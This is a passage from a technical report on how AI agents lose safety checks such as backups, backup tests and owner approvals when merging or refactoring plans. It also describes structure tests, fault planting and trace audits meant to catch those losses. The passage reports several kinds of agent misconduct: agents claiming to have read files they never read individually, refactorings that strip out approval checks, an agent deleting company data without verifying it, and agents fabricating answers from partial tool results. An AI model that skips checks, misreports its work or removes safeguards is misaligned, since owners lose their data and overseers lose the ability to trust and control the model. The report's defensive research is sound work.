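Shin favours the first explanation. If training rewards only the text an agent produces, an agent that says it read 50 files gets the same reward as one that really did. This fits the 97% compliance with recording reasons, which are visible in the text. When Shin removed the batch tool, the average for three models rose from 0% to 75%, and two of them read every file individually. So these two could follow the procedure but used the batch tool when they had it. The argument doesn't apply to training that rewards the tool calls, as in AgentLTL.

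Some evidence suggests that agents decide they already know enough. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions were defined in public code repositories, and told them to read the code and not rely on memory. Under this prompt, the largest model answered correctly about half the time, but every correct answer mentioned at least one name that hadn't appeared in the files it had read. This is a strict test, since an answer fails if it has even one unsupported name. Across the models, 52% of answers were correct for well-known repositories and 24% for obscure ones, which suggests that the models answered partly from memory, though obscure repositories may also differ in other ways, such as size.

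One of Shin's experiments weakens this second explanation. Making the batch tool unreliable had no detectable effect on how often models used it. If the models had weighed whether individual reading was worthwhile, they should have used the unreliable tool less, provided they could tell it was unreliable.

Losing track doesn't seem to be the main cause of the ordering errors, because compliance scores usually varied by less than five percentage points between the shortest and longest arithmetic tasks. It could still explain other cases, such as when Llama read only 24% of the files without the batch tool, perhaps because it stopped partway through.

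Misreading is hardest to rule out in MANTRA, where the manuals are long and a call with wrong inputs counts as missing. In Shin's study, the agents read the files individually after a single correction in all 30 sessions that tested this. That is consistent with either a misunderstanding or a habit that the agent drops when someone objects.

None of these experiments separates all four explanations. For the customer accounts, a company could run the same plan many times on a copy of the database and change one thing at a time:

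| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of saving effort | Let the agent do B2 with one call instead of five | The agent skips B2 less often |
| Judging the step unnecessary | In half the runs, add a note that last week's backup worked | The agent skips B2 more often when it sees the note |
| Losing track | Repeat the list of unfinished steps just before B4 | The agent skips fewer steps with the reminder |
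| Misreading the procedure | Ask the agent beforehand to list what B4 requires | The runs that skip B3 are mostly those where the list omits it |

The reminder could also help an agent that had misread the plan, so the last two tests should be used together. If the agent lists B3 correctly, still has the list in view and merges without approval, neither misreading nor losing track explains the failure well.

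Such an experiment needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in omissions from 20% to 10%. The company could test merging in the same way, by giving the agent tasks A and B separately in half the runs and together in the other half.

It can act before it knows the cause, by withholding any tool that merges all the pairs at once and having the agent report the two dates of birth for each pair before moving to the next. The gate still has to enforce B2 and B3, because some agents skipped steps even with the best of these measures.

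### Coding agents that remove checks from code

A coding agent can remove a check more permanently by deleting it from the program. The risk is greatest during refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Suppose the company's functions for deleting and merging accounts both begin by checking for the owner's approval. These lines look repetitive to an agent tidying the code. If it moves them into one shared step at the start, a single approval may cover both actions. Every later run would have the same fault, even if the plan requires separate approvals.

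Evidence suggests that language models often change more than they should when refactoring code. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had models refactor 150 Java files from 15 open-source projects, which produced 1,455 complete results. An automatic indicator suggested that 290 of them (19.9%) no longer behaved like the original, and 106 (7.3%) broke at least one other piece of code that used the file. Using several agents together instead of a single prompt made no significant difference to the main risks.

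The indicator is a screening signal and can be wrong. Another of the study's screening rules classed 93.8% of the results as high risk, but the researchers could test only 65 results conclusively, and 60 of those passed, including 50 from the high-risk group. These figures also don't count how many changes removed validation or approval code, so the study shows that the danger is plausible but not how common it is.

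In a more direct example, a Reddit user reported in 2026 that a refactoring had removed human-approval checks. This is one unconfirmed anecdote, so it can't show how often such removals happen.

Ordinary tests may miss a removal like this. If the test for merging accounts always supplies an approval, it passes whether or not the code checks for one. The company also needs a test that tries to merge accounts without approval and passes only if the program blocks the merge. The agent shouldn't be able to change that test by itself.

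### The PocketOS deletion

Some harmful actions by AI agents go unchecked because there was never a check in the way, not because merging or shortening removed one. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted data at the company PocketOS without verifying what it was about to do, and the interface it used didn't ask for confirmation.

Protecting the checks in a plan wouldn't have prevented this. The interface itself needed a gate.

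## Testing a merged plan for missing checks

A company can look for missing checks before an agent runs a merged plan on real data. It lists the checks in the original plans, finds out what happened to each, tests the merged plan's structure, plants faults in a copy of the database, and audits the traces. The evidence on structure tests, planted faults and audits comes from ordinary tasks, so it shows what these methods can detect but not how well they work on merged plans.

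### What happened to each check

The list of checks has to come from the original plans, because a deleted check doesn't appear in the merged one. For each check, someone records the hazard it guards against, the action it covers, and its status in the merged plan. A check is "kept" if the same step is still there, "shared" if one step now serves two actions, "replaced" if a different step guards against the same hazard, and "gone" if no step does. Every status except "kept" needs a written reason. For a shared check, the reason should be that the two original steps pass the duplicate test.

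The table compares the five-step plan (A1, A2, A3, A4, B4) with a repaired one. In the repaired plan, the company stops all other changes to the database, makes one full backup, saves the deletion list, and sends the owner both lists in one message.

| Safeguard | Hazard | Action | Five-step plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Backup | The company can't recover a wrongly deleted account | A4 | Kept | Kept, as a full copy |
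| A2. Backup test | The backup turns out to be unusable | A4 | Kept | Kept |
| A3. Approval | The agent deletes an account the owner needs | A4 | Kept | Kept |
| B1. Backup | Undoing a wrong merge brings back the deleted accounts | B4 | Shared with A1, but A4 changes the accounts in between | Replaced by the full copy and the saved deletion list |
| B2. Backup test | The backup for the merge turns out to be unusable | B4 | Shared with A2, which tested only the older backup | Replaced by A2, which tests the full copy |
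| B3. Approval | The agent merges the accounts of two different people | B4 | Shared with A3, but the owner never saw the pairs | Kept, with a separate answer |
| None | Nobody notices a wrong merge | B4 | No check | New step: inspect the merged accounts |

None of the reasons for sharing task B's three safeguards holds in the five-step plan, so the company should reject the plan. The last row appears only because the table lists hazards as well as checks. Neither original plan had a step for that hazard, so just comparing the plans would not have revealed it.

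A language model can draft the list. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks its traces for violations. In a manual inspection of ten extracted rules, nine matched the instructions fully and one had lost a condition. A lost condition could turn "get approval of this list" into "get approval", so a person should still read the draft.

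### Testing the structure with Agentproof

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a program that inspects a workflow without running it. The program reads workflows from four toolkits for building agents and converts each one into a graph. Every node is a step of a certain kind, such as a model call, a tool call, a branch or a human decision. Every edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. The program then runs six structural tests:

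- The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
- Every step it can reach has a way to an exit, so it can't get stuck in a loop.
- No step is a dead end.
- Every move out of a branch has a condition.
- The workflow includes a human decision.
- Every tool step names its tools.

A stricter version of the test requires a human decision on every path to a sensitive tool. The program deletes all the human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If it can still reach the tool, it reports a path that has no human decision.

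This test would catch the two-step plan "delete, merge". But the five-step plan would pass, because A3, a human decision, comes before B4. The company can adapt the test by deleting only B3 from the graph. The search still reaches B4 in the five-step plan, which shows that the merge doesn't depend on its own approval. To test for a new backup, the company can start the search at A4 and delete only B2.

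Agentproof also has a small language for rules about the order of events. The language can't refer to the past, so "no deletion without a prior approval" is hard to express. One of the paper's examples is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, where F means "at some later point". This rule is meant to ensure that someone approves a deployment, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment.

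The language's "until" form, written U, can express a prior requirement if the events have suitable tags. Two rules for the customer accounts could be:

`no_merge U merge_list_approved`

`no_merge U new_backup_tested`

The company's software would put the tag `no_merge` on every event except B4. It would add `merge_list_approved` when the owner approves the pairs, and `new_backup_tested` when a backup made after A4 passes its test. The rules forbid B4 until both have happened. The company can check a simulated trace of the plan against these rules before the agent acts. The five-step plan breaks both rules at B4, while the original eight steps satisfy them. But each rule stops applying once its condition is met, so if the owner later withdrew the approval, the rules would not block B4.

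Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows they had written to include typical mistakes. Five had structural faults, including two with dead ends and one in which agents brainstormed forever. Ten had no human decision, although some of these were low-risk and may not have needed one. In another test, the program found a path that skipped the review of a drafted email, which ten random runs of the workflow had never taken. These results show what the program can detect, but not how common such mistakes are in real workflows.

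Agentproof needs the plan as a graph, so an agent that chooses each call as it goes would have to write the merged plan first and then keep to it. For one of the toolkits, Agentproof recognises a human decision by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would miss a step called "owner approval".

### Planting faults

A plan can have the right structure and still contain a check that doesn't work. Ordinary runs rarely reveal this, because most of them succeed with or without the check. If a hazard comes up in one run out of 1,000 and the check catches 90% of cases, the company would need more than 10,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting the fault makes the hazard come up in every run, so a few runs are enough.

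| Planted fault | What the five-step plan does | What a sound plan does |
|---|---|---|
| The backup from A1 is empty | Stops at A2 | Stops at A2 |
| Any backup made after A4 fails to restore | Merges, because it makes no such backup | Stops at B2 |
| The owner withdraws approval after A4 | Merges, because it doesn't look again | Reads the approval record and stops before B4 |
| The owner never replies about the pairs | Merges on the basis of A3 | Finishes task A and reports that task B is waiting |

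The last fault resembles the tasks in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent can fully reach its goal only by breaking a rule, for example by making an unapproved payment. Nobody is available to give approval, so the best an agent can do is finish part of the work and report what it left undone. The company should likewise count an unfinished merge as a pass for this fault.

Each run with a fault needs a run without one for comparison. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that changes one tool response and keeps the rest the same, so that any difference in the agent's behavior comes from that change. Repeating each comparison also helps, because an agent's behavior can vary between identical runs. In an experiment in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), two runs of the same task without faults ended in the same state only 63% of the time.

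Tests are most informative when the planted fault doesn't produce an error message. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 59% of those with a wrong but plausible value. They also reported problems in 27% of trials with no planted fault, so some of the 59% may be false alarms. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with planted faults. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied access. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. A backup with half the accounts could pass a careless test, so the company should plant a partial backup as well as an empty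 one.

A tool that reports an update it never made is even closer to a backup that doesn't restore. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted such failures in airline bookings, and agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. In a further comparison, the researchers removed a cue to reread the booking, and the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of 115 to all 115. This is direct evidence that losing a prompt to check can matter, although merging didn't cause the loss.

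The company must also make sure each fault takes effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. If the company plants the fault in B2's response and the agent skips B2, the fault never appears. Excluding such runs from the results would hide the omissions the test is supposed to find. It is better to damage the backup itself and count any run that reaches B4 as a failure.

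### Auditing the trace for evidence

An audit can find a missing check even when nothing goes wrong. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a customer asked an agent to cancel two flights. The agent cancelled the right ones and got a perfect score, but never looked at the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Of 58 perfect-score runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, 48 broke at least one rule about procedure. Many of the violations were harmless, such as writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, so 48 out of 58 is not the rate of lost safeguards.

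*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs, depending on the model and task type. These violations also include giving customers wrong information. Some benchmarks can't detect a missing read. *Gaia2* (2026), for example, leaves reads out of its scoring because an agent can reach the right result by reading different things.

The Goal-Plan-Action framework divides an audit among several language-model judges, each of which looks for one kind of problem. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on research-agent traces whose errors experts had already labelled. In the test set, the judges together found 267 of 281 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%) in the traces. A single judge with a general prompt found at most 55% and located at most 49%.

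These totals cover all kinds of errors, so they don't show how often the judges would catch a missing safeguard. The results for individual judges are more useful:

| Judge | What it looks for | Labelled errors found | Flags that matched a labelled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan adherence | Planned steps that the agent skipped or changed | 89% | 52% |
| Logical consistency | Claims without support, and ignored instructions | 83% | 76% |
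| Tool calling | Wrong inputs and misread results | 97% | 88% |
| Execution efficiency | Repeated or wasted steps | 93% | 76% |

The plan-adherence judge is the most relevant to B2 and B3, but about half of its flags didn't match a labelled error. Some of these flags may have marked real errors that the experts missed. A person should read the judge's flags before acting on them.

One version of the logical-consistency judge's instructions includes looking for claims of verification that have no matching evidence in the trace. For the customer accounts, the auditor can apply this as follows:

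1. Find every statement in which the agent claims to have tested, confirmed or obtained something.
2. Find the tool call that would support the claim, and make sure it came before the action.
3. Read the result, and not just the agent's description of it.
4. Confirm that the result concerns the right backup or list.
5. Flag the claim if any of this is missing.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) also measures how often agents invent results without calling any tool, so the second step is necessary even when the agent gives precise figures.

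Ordinary code can do most of this for B2 and B3, because the restore test and the approval leave records in a fixed format. Rules in a language such as AgentLTL can test their order. The judges are more useful for checks that leave no standard record, such as comparing two customers' notes.

The execution-efficiency judge gives its top score when the agent does each relevant action exactly once, and it lowers the score for verification it classifies as redundant. Its instructions allow verification that provides new information, but the judge has to identify it correctly. If the company uses this score to shorten its plans, it could reward the removal of B2.

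### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the company audits n runs and finds no missing checks. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs with no lost check | Highest plausible rate of loss |
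|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

He et al. report a similar upper limit of 11% for zero in 30 runs, using a slightly more cautious calculation. Losing one check in 100 runs, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the loss rate to about 4.7%.

Repeating the same plan gives less information than testing different ones. Suppose the 100 runs cover 25 plans, with four runs each, and results for the same plan have a correlation of 0.3. The runs then give about as much information as 100 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 53 independent runs, and the limit rises from 3% to about 5.5%. The result also applies only to plans like those tested, so finding no missing checks in plans for customer accounts is weak evidence about plans for payments.

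Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what else protects the data. It may be low enough if a gate would block the merge anyway. Without a gate, an agent that merges accounts 1,000 times a year could miss B3 ten times.

### An experiment on merging itself

No published study seems to have run the same tasks separately and merged and then counted the lost checks. Such an experiment could vary three things:

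- **Merging:** the agent does the two tasks in separate sessions, or combines them into one plan.
- **Marking:** the instructions describe the checks normally, or mark them as protected and give the reason.
- **Duplicates:** the repeated check is a real duplicate, or only looks like one.

This gives eight conditions. In a pair with a real duplicate, both tasks could delete the same inactive accounts as their first change, and both plans could test the same backup before doing so. One test is then enough. In a pair with a false duplicate, one task deletes accounts and the other merges them, so each needs its own test. The two checks should have the same wording in both cases, so that the agent has to work out the difference from the plan.

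Each run should use a copy of the database, with a gate that records missing checks but doesn't block anything. If the gate blocked the merge, the agent might go back and do the check, which would hide the omission. A program can record whether the check is in the written plan and whether it is in the trace. A check missing from both probably disappeared during planning, while one missing only from the trace disappeared during execution.

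For false duplicates, the main result is the share of runs that lose the later check. If L is this share, the effect of merging is

L(merged) − L(separate)

The researchers would calculate this for marked and unmarked checks. Suppose unmarked checks disappear in 10% of separate runs and 20% of merged ones, while marked checks disappear in 10% of both. Merging then raises the loss rate by ten percentage points, but only for unmarked checks. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 340 independent runs per condition, or about 2,700 in total. Using the same task pairs in every condition could reduce this number, because differences between the tasks would largely cancel out.

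For real duplicates, the researchers would count how often a merged plan repeats a check needlessly, because otherwise an agent that never removed anything would look perfect. An agent that drops real and false duplicates equally often is probably judging checks by their wording, while one that drops mostly real duplicates is probably taking the state of the data into account.

A merged session is also longer than either separate one, and length alone might cause the agent to omit checks. The researchers could test this by adding a group in which the agent gets both tasks in one session but has to finish one plan before starting the other. If this group omits as many checks as the merged group, the longer session is a more likely cause than the merging.
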